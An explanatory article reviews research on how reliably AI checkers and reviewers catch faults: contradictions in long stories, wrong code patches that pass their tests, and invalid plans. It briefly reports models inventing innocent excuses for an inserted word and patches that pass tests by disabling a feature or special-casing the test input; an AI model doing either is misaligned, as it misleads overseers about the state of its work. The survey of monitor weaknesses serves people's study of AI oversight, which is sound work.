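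The team also ran its best checker on stories written by AI. It flagged 31% of a set of original fairy tales but 45% of GPT-4o's summaries of them, the lowest rate of any model tested. Many of these faults came from omissions. In one tale, a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. Each sentence in Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary was faithful to the original, but the summary omitted the brothers, so the dragon was supposed to be asleep when he chased the prince.

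### Contradictions in stories of 9,000 words

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined the contradictions that models introduce by accident when they write at length. Its benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts, most of which ask for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An automatic checker then looks for five categories of error:

- **Timeline and plot:** a character is in two places at once.
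- **Characterisation:** a woman claims never to have met someone she spent a summer with.
- **World-building and setting:** a wizard casts three great spells in a row after the story has said that one is exhausting.
- **Factual detail:** a character's green eyes turn brown.
- **Narrative and style:** the narrator switches from "I" to "he" in the middle of a scene.

The checker is OpenAI's o4-mini with a series of instructions. It searches the story separately for each category and extracts passages that might conflict. It then compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For each contradiction it records the two quotations, their positions and an explanation. Extracting a few suspicious passages first avoids most of the 19,900 comparisons, but the checker misses any contradiction whose passages it fails to extract. Because it compares passages only in pairs,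 it also can't catch a contradiction between three passages when each pair is compatible.

Factual and timeline errors were the most common. GPT-5 had the fewest errors overall, with 0.11 per 10,000 words, compared with 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For most of the error types whose positions Li and colleagues report, the original fact appeared on average 20% to 24% of the way through the story and the contradiction 34% to 49% of the way through. They were on average 23% to 31% of the story apart, or roughly 2,000 to 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. The exception was changes of narrative perspective, where the average distance was under 5%.

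These positions are only for the errors the checker found, which may not be typical of all the errors in the stories. If contradictory passages were equally likely anywhere, their positions would average 50%. The reported errors lean towards the first half. Models may make more mistakes there, or o4-mini may detect errors better near the beginning of a long story than near the end.

### How reliable is the ConStory checker?

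To test the checker, Li and colleagues had another model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors, five per story and 200 per category. The checker found 550 of the errors, and 88% of its 622 flags matched a planted error.

The checker therefore misses nearly half of the errors even when a model has planted them on purpose, and accidental ones may be subtler. Its precision of 88% is also hard to apply elsewhere. The other 72 flags, which matched no planted error, average 0.36 per story. That is four times the rate of all flags the checker raised on stories by GPT-5. Some of the 72 may have been genuine errors that nobody planted. Either way, results on stories with many errors are a poor guide to how the checker behaves on stories with almost none. The test included no error-free stories, so it provides no false alarm rate, which is needed to compute d′.

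Two professional web novelists read the same 200 stories and did much worse, finding on average about 14% of the planted errors (the paper elsewhere gives 17%). Li and colleagues conclude that their checker is more reliable than human judgement. But the writers were paid a dollar a story and finished all 200 within two days. Working eight hours a day, they would have had less than five minutes for each story, so the result mainly shows how people perform when rushed.

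The test allows a rough comparison between near and distant contradictions. The checker found 60% of the planted timeline errors and 62.5% of the factual ones, but only 35% of those in narrative and style, the category that includes changes of perspective. It therefore did worst in a category where at least some of the conflicting passages are close together. Shifts of tone and style may have been harder to catch because they are also matters of taste, but nothing in these results suggests that distance was the checker's main difficulty.

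### An odd word in the model's own reply

A word that makes no sense in its own sentence is harder to overlook than a contradiction in a long story. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether models would remark on such a word in their own replies. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each based on all the text so far. While a model answered a simple question, a program replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and let the model continue from the altered text.

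Cetoli put 100 questions to 19 open models, with 100 different replacement words and the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for shared false memories. Three of the 19 models also judged, by vote, whether each reply mentioned that a word was out of place. The share of replies that did ranged from 1% for Phi-4 to 46% for Qwen2.5-14B. Between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, and 12% to 48% still gave the right answer.

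Fewer than one in 1,000 replies mentioned that a word had been substituted. Models that did comment on the word usually invented an innocent explanation. One called it a typo in the user's question, and another apologised for a mistake it hadn't made.

So models often fail to report even a glaring local fault. However, these models were answering questions and hadn't been asked to look for errors, so they are only loosely comparable to checkers. The largest had 72 billion parameters, and none was a frontier model.

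### Do models register oddities they don't report?

Researchers can look for signs of detection in the probabilities a model assigns to words. The surprisal of a word is

surprisal = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the model gave the word, based on the text before it. Suppose a sentence begins "She spread butter on the", and a model gives "bread" a probability of 1/4 and "gravel" a probability of 1/1,024. The surprisal of "bread" is 2 bits and that of "gravel" is 10 bits. Each extra bit means that the model considered the word half as likely.

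In all 19 models in Cetoli's experiment, average surprisal over the eight tokens (words or word fragments) after a swap was 0.09 to 0.78 bits higher than in an untouched answer to the same question. The models with the largest rises didn't comment most often. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise and flagged 13% of its replies, while Qwen2.5-14B had a rise about a third as large and flagged 46%.

Cetoli concludes that every model registers the change internally, but this may be too strong. A garbled sentence is harder to continue, so surprisal would probably rise even in a model that could not detect that a particular word was wrong.

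Surprisal can also be too low when a text contradicts itself. People make a similar mistake, called a *coherence illusion*, when they accept a sentence that contradicts the story because some of its words match something mentioned earlier. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on Dutch stories from experiments with human readers. In one set, Megan eats one piece of fruit and doesn't eat another. The next morning, she "again" eats an apple. The table lists the four versions and their rank by the models' average surprisal at the word "apple".

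| Megan ate | Megan did not eat | Does "again" make sense? | Surprisal at "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apple | An apple | Yes | Lowest |
| An apple | A pear | Yes | Second lowest |
| A pear | An apple | No | Second highest |
| A pear | A pear | No | Highest |

The last two versions are equally incoherent, since Megan had not eaten an apple in either. But human readers process the sentence more easily when the story has mentioned an apple that she didn't eat, and in one experiment they also rated such stories as more acceptable. All ten models, six of them trained mainly on Dutch, similarly had lower surprisal when the story mentioned the irrelevant apple.

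A simpler explanation is that models give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared. Takmaz and colleagues regard this tendency as closely related to the illusion. The illusion was incomplete in the stories with "again", where the models' surprisal was still higher for both incoherent versions than for either coherent one. With "too" instead of "again", the Dutch models hardly distinguished a coherent story from the illusion.

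The result suggests that a checker that uses surprisal to find contradictions may miss some of them. A long report about two cities will mention both many times, so the wrong city's name may have very low surprisal. However, the models in this study had at most about nine billion parameters, and nobody asked them whether the stories made sense.

### False, improbable and impossible

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that language models' predictions don't reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. A more recent study compared the internal states of GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and other open models as they processed sentences about commonplace, improbable and impossible events. It found that models understand the world "on a basic level", according to Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026). If both results hold, a model's internal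 states may distinguish impossible events better than its predictions do.

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) compared the internal activity of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, with its answers. Lee tested it on 85 statements based on 17 philosophical puzzles, such as an object that is entirely red and not red at the same time. Each puzzle came in four wordings, along with a similar statement that made sense, such as an object that is red on one side only. The model had to label each statement coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined (raising an open question).

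The model got 55% of the labels right and called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes. When the labels were reduced to coherent or problematic, it objected to 93% of the problematic statements but also to 59% of the coherent ones. Its accuracy on the two groups averaged 67%.

Lee then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates two groups of statements along a single direction in the model's internal activity. Lee tested it only on statements from puzzles that weren't used in training. At the best of 35 depths in the network, the probe averaged 79% on the two groups. Classifiers given only a statement's words or length scored close to 50%. The probe did better than the model's own answers, which suggests that the model had some information about coherence that it didn't use.

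Seventeen puzzles is a tiny sample. Lee also wrote every coherent statement as a control, so the probe may have picked up something else that the controls had in common. Finding information in a model's activity does not show that the model relies on it, and Lee did not alter the activity to see whether the answers changed.

The study also can't show whether the probe detects impossibility in particular, because it contains no group of statements that are possible but plainly false.

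### Do a model's probabilities agree with one another?

Some checkers score how plausible a text is instead of naming its faults. They can score the whole text at once, or estimate the probability of each part and combine the results. The laws of probability require both methods to give the same answer.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on one of these laws, the law of total probability:

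P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Here X is the claim in question, z stands for each possible state of some hidden fact, and P(X | z) is the probability of X if that state holds. In one item, three sources with known track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The hidden fact is whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. Overall, then, the chance is

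0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so that a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. He then compared the model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers, measuring the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12, or less than two percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap, at 0.37. When the records contained every number and the task was a simple calculation, all seven models were almost perfectly consistent.

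The hardest items are the most relevant to checking a long text. In these, a claim was true only if several linked sub-claims were all true, and the evidence was given in words such as "usually" instead of numbers. The gap averaged 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Haiku. A gap of 0.80 is the difference between 50% and 69%, so Haiku could score the same claim quite differently depending on whether it judged the claim as a whole or in parts.

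Neither method was reliably better. The answer built from the parts was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. When Potash asked the same question in three wordings, the wording that produced more reasoning did not produce more consistent answers.

A large gap can still serve as a warning. Across the seven models, direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those with a gap below 0.1, although the two most consistent models had few large gaps. Without knowing the right answer, an overseer could score a report as a whole, score it again from its parts, and send it to a person if the two scores were far apart.

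A small gap is much weaker evidence that a score is right. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the truth by 0.34 on average, four times its average gap. Part of that error comes from turning words like "usually" into numbers, which has no single correct answer. But if a checker misses a contradiction both when scoring the whole report and when scoring its parts, the two scores can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Potash tested only probability questions, so we don't know how often this happens with real reports.

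## How often do AI reviewers accept code that passes its tests and is still wrong?

A checker can test a program by running it, which it can't do with a story. Software projects therefore keep tests, small programs that run the code on a chosen input and compare the output with the right answer. Most benchmarks count a problem as solved if a patch, meaning a proposed change to the code, makes the tests for that problem pass without breaking any others.

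### Why passing the tests is not enough

A test covers only the cases its author thought of. Suppose a library emails people about overdue books, and some of them complain about reminders for books they have already brought back. An AI agent tries to fix this by adding the `if any` check and the `return` below it:

```python
def send_reminder(borrower):
    if any(loan.returned for loan in borrower.loans):
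        return
    overdue = [loan.title for loan in borrower.loans if loan.overdue]
    if overdue:
        email(borrower, overdue)
```

The library's reminder code has two tests. In one, a borrower has returned her only book late and should get no email. In the other, a borrower still has his only book, which is overdue, and should get one. The patch passes both. But when it finds a returned book, it skips the borrower instead of just that book, so anyone who has ever returned a book will never get another reminder, and before long the library would be reminding almost nobody.

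This is a *plausible-but-wrong patch*, a code change that passes the available tests but does not do what was asked. Each line is valid, and a reviewer sees the problem only by comparing the patch with the purpose of the reminders. The fault here is global, but some plausible-but-wrong patches contain an ordinary local mistake that the tests miss.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes how a patch for a security flaw can pass its tests by disabling the feature that crashes or by treating the one input used in the test as a special case. Such a patch can be worse than no fix, because developers believe the flaw is gone.

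### How many passing patches are wrong?

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from Python projects on GitHub. An agent receives an issue and the project's code and writes a patch. The benchmark then checks the patch with tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) built stronger tests for all 500 issues. A language model first wrote extra tests from the issue and the official fix, focusing on lines that the fix affected and no test had reached. It then wrote subtly wrong versions of the fix and added a test to reject each one that passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, about one in five. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

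In one example, the task was to change how Django, a Python web framework, passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail with a password stored as a number.

Yu and colleagues classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handle the main case but miss others. An incomplete fix may contain nothing that looks wrong, like the moving schedule that forgets the keys. At least 14 of the rest were smaller errors, such as a wrong data type or an off-by-one boundary.

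The share of wrong patches depends on which patches people examine and how. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier manual analysis of 251 patches from one agent, which found that 12.75% were incorrect but passed their tests.

The gap looks much larger for crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), agents stopped 74% of crashes at the first attempt, but only about 20% of their patches closely matched the developers' fix. The others may still be correct, because the AI judge that compared the patches required the same structure and logic, and a bug can have more than one good fix.

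### Ninety patches and three reviewers

Few studies test whether an AI reviewer catches wrong patches that pass their tests when it has the tools to do so. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django issues. All 90 passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. After rechecking the labels, the researchers counted 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct, mostly based on the stronger tests from SWE-ABS.

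Three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers, for a total of 810 reviews. The reviewers had the issue and the project's full code. They could run commands and write their own tests, but they had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix or the tests used to set the labels. They were told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

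The table gives the share of wrong patches each reviewer accepted (its miss rate) and the share of correct patches it rejected (its false alarm rate). The d′ values combine these two rates into a measure of how well each reviewer separates wrong patches from correct ones.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | 1.1 |
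| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 47% | 6% | 1.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% | 1.7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% | 1.2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 60% | 9% | 1.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% | 1.4 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | 0.8 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 64% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% | 1.2 |

High effort reduced the share of wrong patches accepted from 65–78% to 45–51%. Opus made most of its gain between low and medium effort. Haiku rejected more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, but it also rejected more correct ones, so it was no better at telling them apart. The d′ values are rough, since 6% of 35 patches is only two.

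Opus accepted 18 patches at low effort without producing any reasoning before its answer, and six of those patches were wrong. It ran no tests in 23 of its 90 low-effort reviews.

Repeating a review with the same model may not help much. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches again at high effort, it didn't change any of its verdicts. Adding a different model helped somewhat. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches, Haiku at high effort rejected 27, and 22 patches were rejected by both. Requiring approval from both models would have stopped 34 of the wrong patches and let 21 through.

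Two of the three researchers are connected with Trust My Bot, a tool that has an AI review every change. Their conclusion that none of the nine settings is a strong safeguard doesn't favor such tools. The study had no human reviewers for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

### What this would mean for 1,000 patches

More than half of the patches in the experiment were wrong, a far higher share than one would expect in a real project. Shen and colleagues found that 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the original tests fail the stronger ones. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 passing patches would contain 167 wrong patches and 833 correct ones.

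Suppose Opus reviews the batch at high effort:

- **Wrong patches accepted:** 167 × 0.45 ≈ 75
- **Wrong patches rejected:** 167 − 75 = 92
- **Correct patches rejected:** 833 × 0.057 ≈ 48
- **Correct patches accepted:** 833 − 48 = 785

About 91% of the 860 patches the reviewer accepts are correct, compared with 83% without review. About a third of its 140 rejections are mistakes. Haiku at low effort would accept about 131 of the wrong patches.

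### Were the patches really wrong?

The study's main weakness is its definition of a wrong patch. The stronger tests come from the official fix, which may do more than the issue describes. A reviewer who had only the issue could reasonably approve a patch that fails a test of that extra behavior. The Django password case may be an example, because a request to change how the program receives a password doesn't obviously require support for numbers.

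Shen and colleagues used Opus to classify each wrong patch by whether the issue required the behaviour that the failing test checks. The result was yes for 6 patches, no for 32 and unclear for 14. The other three had no failing test, because the researchers had found the faults in those patches by comparing them with the official fix.

Without the 32 patches whose issue may not require the tested behaviour, 23 wrong patches remain. At high effort, Opus accepted 8 of them (35%), Sonnet 9 (39%) and Haiku 11 (48%). At low effort, they accepted 13, 12 and 17. The reviewers still missed many faults, but 23 patches are too few to establish that any model reviews better at high effort than at low effort.

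If the same proportion of the 167 patches counted as wrong in the 1,000-patch example were actually acceptable, about 24 faulty patches would get past Opus instead of 75.

The results are more encouraging for the six clearest cases. At high effort, Opus and Sonnet each accepted only one, and Haiku accepted two. But six patches are far too few for a reliable rate. Opus also classified faults that it had missed as a reviewer, so its classifications may be too lenient, and nobody has checked them by hand.

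The researchers also corrected 11 of the 90 labels after the reviews were finished. Acceptance rates at high effort are somewhat higher, at 55% to 58%, with the original labels (60 wrong patches and 30 correct ones).

### Noticing a fault and approving the patch anyway

Reviewers wrote comments as well as verdicts, and Shen and colleagues checked the comments for faults that a reviewer described but did not act on. Across the nine settings, reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, they named the defect that made the patch wrong, and in another 64 they named it in part.

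At high effort, Opus named the right defect in 36 of the 55 wrong patches (65%), but accepted 14 of those 36 anyway. It rejected the other 22, or 40% of all the wrong patches. The corresponding figures are 62% and 40% for Sonnet, and 60% and 31% for Haiku.

In many of the misses, therefore, the reviewer saw the problem but decided that it didn't matter or was outside the issue. Given the doubts about the labels, that decision may often have been right. A project could still catch some of these faults by having somebody read the comments on approved patches, although the reviewers also raised specific concerns about some wrong patches without naming the real defect.

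Rejections need a similar check, because a reviewer can reject a wrong patch without finding the tested defect. In the 205 rejections of wrong patches, reviewers named the tested defect in 146, part of it in 23 and something else in 36. In some of those 36, they may have found another real defect. Language models did all of this sorting, and no person checked it.

### Remembering the official fix

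All the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from before 2024, and the official fixes are public. A model trained on a fix could compare the patch with the memorized fix instead of working out what the issue requires.

To measure how much Opus remembered, the researchers gave it only the text of each issue and asked it to write the official fix. On average, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that didn't appear in the issue, and for 38 of 67 issues it reproduced all of them.

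At high effort, Opus accepted more of the wrong patches when it could recall the whole fix (57%) than when it could recall only part of it (31%), although one might expect recall to help a reviewer spot patches that differ from the fix. It also accepted more of them in reviews that seemed to rely on memory (71%) than in the others (46%).

Opus may accept a patch because it looks like the fix it remembers, and overlook the difference that matters. Or the issues it remembers best may be harder to review. The study can't separate these explanations, and it tested only Opus for memory. Either way, results from famous public code may not hold for a company's private code, where there is no official fix to remember.

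Memory also affects the agents that write patches. Huang and colleagues found that agents matched the developers' fix up to 25% more often for bugs fixed before the model's training data ended than for bugs fixed later.

### Judges that only read the patch

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested AI reviewers that couldn't run anything. These judges saw only the issue and the patch, and had to say whether the patch resolved the issue. The patches came from 35 coding agents working on 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. The three judges in the main analysis were GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

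Li counted a patch as failed if it didn't pass the benchmark's own tests, so running those tests would have caught every failed patch. But the wrong patches in Shen and colleagues' study had all passed them.

Li found that the judges accepted more failed patches from more capable agents, even when comparing patches for the same issue. The pattern held in a follow-up with eight versions of another coding agent. The rank correlation between a version's ability and the share of its failed patches that judges accepted averaged 0.94. Better agents may make mistakes that look more like good work. If so, a miss rate measured on today's patches will be too low for a stronger agent's patches.

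Li showed judges the agent's closing message for some patches but not others, and the message did not make them measurably more likely to accept failed patches. This tested a version of the idea that stronger agents may simply describe their work more persuasively. The main experiment left those messages out, so any persuasion there would have had to come from the code itself.

### A judge with a list of requirements

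A reviewer might do better if someone first wrote down what a correct fix must do. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google, 2025) tried this on bugs found by sanitizers, tools that detect problems such as the use of uninitialised memory. For each bug, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the bug report and the official fix to draft a rubric containing the bug's cause, the requirements for a fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. Engineers corrected the rubric, and Gemini then used it to judge patches.

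An AI agent wrote 1,000 patches for 50 bugs, and 504 of the patches passed the test that reproduced the bug. The judge rejected 219 of those 504 (43%).

Not every rejected patch was broken. About 61% of the rejections were for violating a requirement in the rubric, which could concern style or where the fix belonged in the code, and some of those patches did stop the bug. The other 39%, about 86 patches or 17% of those that passed their tests, were for missing the root cause, leaving the fix incomplete or introducing a new problem. The judge also made mistakes, such as rejecting five patches for compilation errors when all five had compiled and passed their tests.

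Shi and colleagues checked the judge against a human consensus on 115 passing patches. The judge accepted 22 of the 71 patches that people considered invalid (31%) and rejected 3 of the 44 valid ones (7%). These rates give a d′ of about 2.0, slightly better than the best Claude reviewer, but the judge had a rubric based on the official fix, which isn't available for a new bug.

Before the engineers corrected the rubrics, the judge rejected about a third of the valid patches, largely because the drafts required the same solution as the official fix. The engineers had to edit 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting material. A list of requirements can therefore make a judge too strict as well as too narrow.

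### How does anyone know that a patch is wrong?

People often disagree about whether a patch is correct. Shi and colleagues asked three engineers to judge 52 patches, each using a rubric they had written. Their agreement was 0.31 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The engineers disagreed about the cause of the bug, whether unnecessary changes were acceptable, and sometimes what the code did. When three other engineers used shared rubrics, agreement rose to 0.66.

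Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, examined how 33 studies establish that a patch is correct. They argue that passing tests shows only that a patch satisfies those tests. Calling it correct also requires deciding what the software should do in cases the tests don't cover.

One of the studies they audited, PatchDiff, shows how hard that decision can be. It began with 877 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Running all the developers' tests, rather than only the benchmark's selection, showed that 68 were wrong. The researchers then ran each patch and the official fix on newly generated inputs. The two behaved differently in 260 cases, only 45 of which were among the 68.

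A patch can differ from the official fix and still be correct, so people inspected 77 of the 260 patches. They judged 22 to be incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. The share of those 77 patches that are wrong could be from 29% to 95%. Any miss rate for AI reviewers that counts every difference from the official fix as an error has the same uncertainty.

Stronger tests can also reject good patches. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand and found that some tests for 53 of the 500 issues depended on details of the official fix. They corrected these before reporting their results. Even so, Shen and colleagues later reclassified seven of the 60 supposedly wrong patches in their sample because the failing test checked a detail the issue didn't specify, and an eighth because the test was broken.

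When an agent writes its own tests, it may misread the issue the same way in both the patch and the tests. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 22% of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed AI-generated tests failed tests the model hadn't seen. For GPT-4o the figure was 33%. After the models revised their patches in response to the generated tests, more patches passed those tests, but the shares of passing patches that failed the unseen tests rose to 25% and 36%. These models are old, but the reason for keeping some tests hidden applies to newer models too.

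### Design choices that no single line reveals

So far, a wrong patch has meant one that makes a program behave incorrectly. Reviewers also reject patches that work but don't suit the project. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 papers and found that benchmarks for AI reviewers neglect these wider judgements, such as how a change affects the rest of a system.

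DesignReviewBench addresses part of that gap. Zhou, Yu and colleagues built it from public discussions among the developers who maintain the Linux kernel's memory management (*Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel*, 2026).

A line-level defect is a mistake in the code, such as reading past the end of a list, while a design trade-off is a choice between working solutions with different advantages. In one discussion, a patch had to clear a large block of memory so that old data wouldn't leak into another program. Two functions could clear it correctly. One is as fast as possible, and the other pauses regularly to let other tasks run, which keeps the computer responsive. To choose between them, a reviewer has to know how large the blocks are and how the kernel shares out processor time, and neither fact is in the line that calls the function.

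The benchmark has 72 sets of related patches and 79 trade-offs. In every case, human reviewers had discussed at least two real alternatives, and the version merged into the kernel differed meaningfully from the original design. AI reviewers received the original patches and the code as it stood at the time. Their instructions explicitly asked for design trade-offs, so misdirected instructions can't explain what they missed.

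Three AI judges compared the reviewers' comments with the trade-offs in the benchmark. A comment earned 1 point for an exact match and 0.5 for a partial one. Precision is the average score of a reviewer's comments, and recall is the average score across the trade-offs it should have found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
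|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | 0.087 | 0.274 | 0.132 |
| OpenCode | 0.136 | 0.236 | 0.173 |
| Codex | 0.173 | 0.272 | 0.211 |
| Sashiko | 0.151 | 0.363 | 0.213 |
| DesignLore | 0.189 | 0.411 | 0.259 |

All five used GPT-5.6 Luna, which is not OpenAI's strongest model. DesignLore, Zhou and colleagues' own system, gives OpenCode a searchable record of past design decisions. With another model, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, DesignLore's F1 rose to 0.297 and its recall to 0.649, so these scores depend heavily on the model.

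The low precision is hard to interpret. The benchmark contains only trade-offs that people raised and that led to a change, so a sensible comment about anything else counts as a mistake. Recall is a better guide to what the reviewers missed, and the four existing systems earned only 24% to 36% of the available credit. But a reviewer that misses a trade-off hasn't always approved a bad design, because the original may also have been reasonable.

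Zhou and colleagues didn't test the same systems on line-level defects of similar seriousness, so their results can't show that design problems are harder to find. In a 2026 audit study of deliberately sabotaged research code, auditors located altered design choices and omissions less often than logic errors, but a detection rate for sabotage doesn't mean the same thing as one for accidental errors.

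Most of DesignLore's improvement came from making the system list possible design concerns and then check each one against the code, not from giving it access to past decisions. Giving OpenCode the record of past decisions raised its F1 from 0.173 to 0.184, and organising that record by the kind of code involved raised it to 0.192. Adding the listing and checking step raised F1 to 0.259 and nearly doubled recall, from 0.207 to 0.411, while precision hardly changed.

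## Can AI reviewers reject a plan or an argument whose every step looks right?

A program can determine whether a simple plan works if someone has written down what each action requires and changes, whereas engineers often disagree about whether a code change is correct. Plans are therefore a good test of whether a checker notices when sensible steps don't work together.

### What makes a plan valid

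In formal planning, a *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which are the facts it adds or removes. If S is the state before an action, the state after it is

S′ = (S − facts removed) ∪ facts added

A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when that action is taken and the goal holds at the end. Suppose somebody wants to replace a ceiling lamp with a heavier one that needs new holes.

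| Step | Must be true before | True afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Switch off the power | Power is on | Power is off |
| 2. Take down the old lamp | Power is off | Ceiling is clear |
| 3. Drill holes with a plug-in drill | Power is on, ceiling is clear | Holes are ready |
| 4. Fix and wire the new lamp | Power is off, holes are ready | New lamp is up |

Each step is sensible on its own, and any electrician would approve of the first. But the first step also cuts power to the drill, so the plan fails at the third. Using a cordless drill would fix the plan.

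The program used in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) checks that every line names a possible action, that each action's preconditions hold in the state left by the earlier ones, and that the goal holds after the last action. Like a careless reader, it checks one action at a time, but it catches the drill error because it tracks the state. It can't detect violations of conditions that nobody wrote down.

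It can be hard to keep that record in one's head when actions repeatedly switch a fact on and off, because only the latest change counts. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) proves that a simplified mathematical model of transformers, the networks behind most language models, can't tell valid plans from invalid ones in some domains where this happens.

### Language models as plan checkers

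The first results were poor. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati had GPT-4 write and check plans for Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot hand stacks blocks and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected one of 55 valid ones.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati reported better figures in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024). GPT-4 accepted 19% of invalid Blocksworld plans and rejected 15% of valid ones, although these rates don't match the overall accuracy the paper gives. When the same puzzle used misleading names for the actions and objects, GPT-4 accepted only 2 of 397 invalid plans. But it also rejected 100 of 103 valid ones, so its low false acceptance rate came from rejecting nearly everything.

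Such findings led Kambhampati and colleagues to propose that language models should suggest plans and external programs should check them. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) calls this view LLM-Modulo.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, showed that results depend heavily on how a model checks its plans. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote Blocksworld plans, then criticised and revised them for up to ten rounds. About 56% of its first plans were correct. In the most detailed version of the critique, the model had the puzzle's rules and had to state each action's preconditions, check them and write down the resulting state. Each row below removes something from the version above it.

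| Instructions to the critic | Correct plans at the end |
|---|---|
| Rules of the puzzle and three-part check of each action | 79.5% |
| Three-part check without the rules | 74.4% |
| Only told to verify each action | 64.0% |
| Only told to verify the plan by reasoning | 57.5% |

The general instruction to verify the plan had almost no effect. The detailed instructions made the model keep the same record as the formal program, so it could notice a conflict with an early step by looking at the latest state. False acceptances remained the most common error, and false rejections were very rare. The final scores also depend on how well Gemini revised its plans, so they don't measure checking alone. The model also dates from 2024.

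Later studies used newer judges but less exact tests. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) had four models look for redundant, contradictory and missing actions in records of people doing household tasks. In a single pass, the models missed 20% to 32% of the faulty actions, and 85% to 100% of their objections were right. They often overlooked an object that somebody picked up early and used much later. Hariharan and colleagues didn't report separate miss rates for missing and contradictory actions.

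AI criticism can improve plans even when it is imperfect. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), agents that revised their plans after a critique by Gemini 3 Pro did better than agents that carried out their first drafts, with average reward rising by 0.03 to 0.07 on one of the two test sets. But an AI reviewer's verdicts can change when it judges the same plans again. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) had GPT-5-mini judge the same set of plans three times, and the share it judged successful varied by as much as 12 percentage points on one task.

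Most of these tests also mix local and global faults. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) found that 58.3% of invalid plans written by language models broke a rule at the first action. A checker can find such a fault by comparing that action with the starting state. A miss rate for model-written plans therefore doesn't show how often a checker misses an early step that ruins a later one.

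### Limits on a step and limits on the whole

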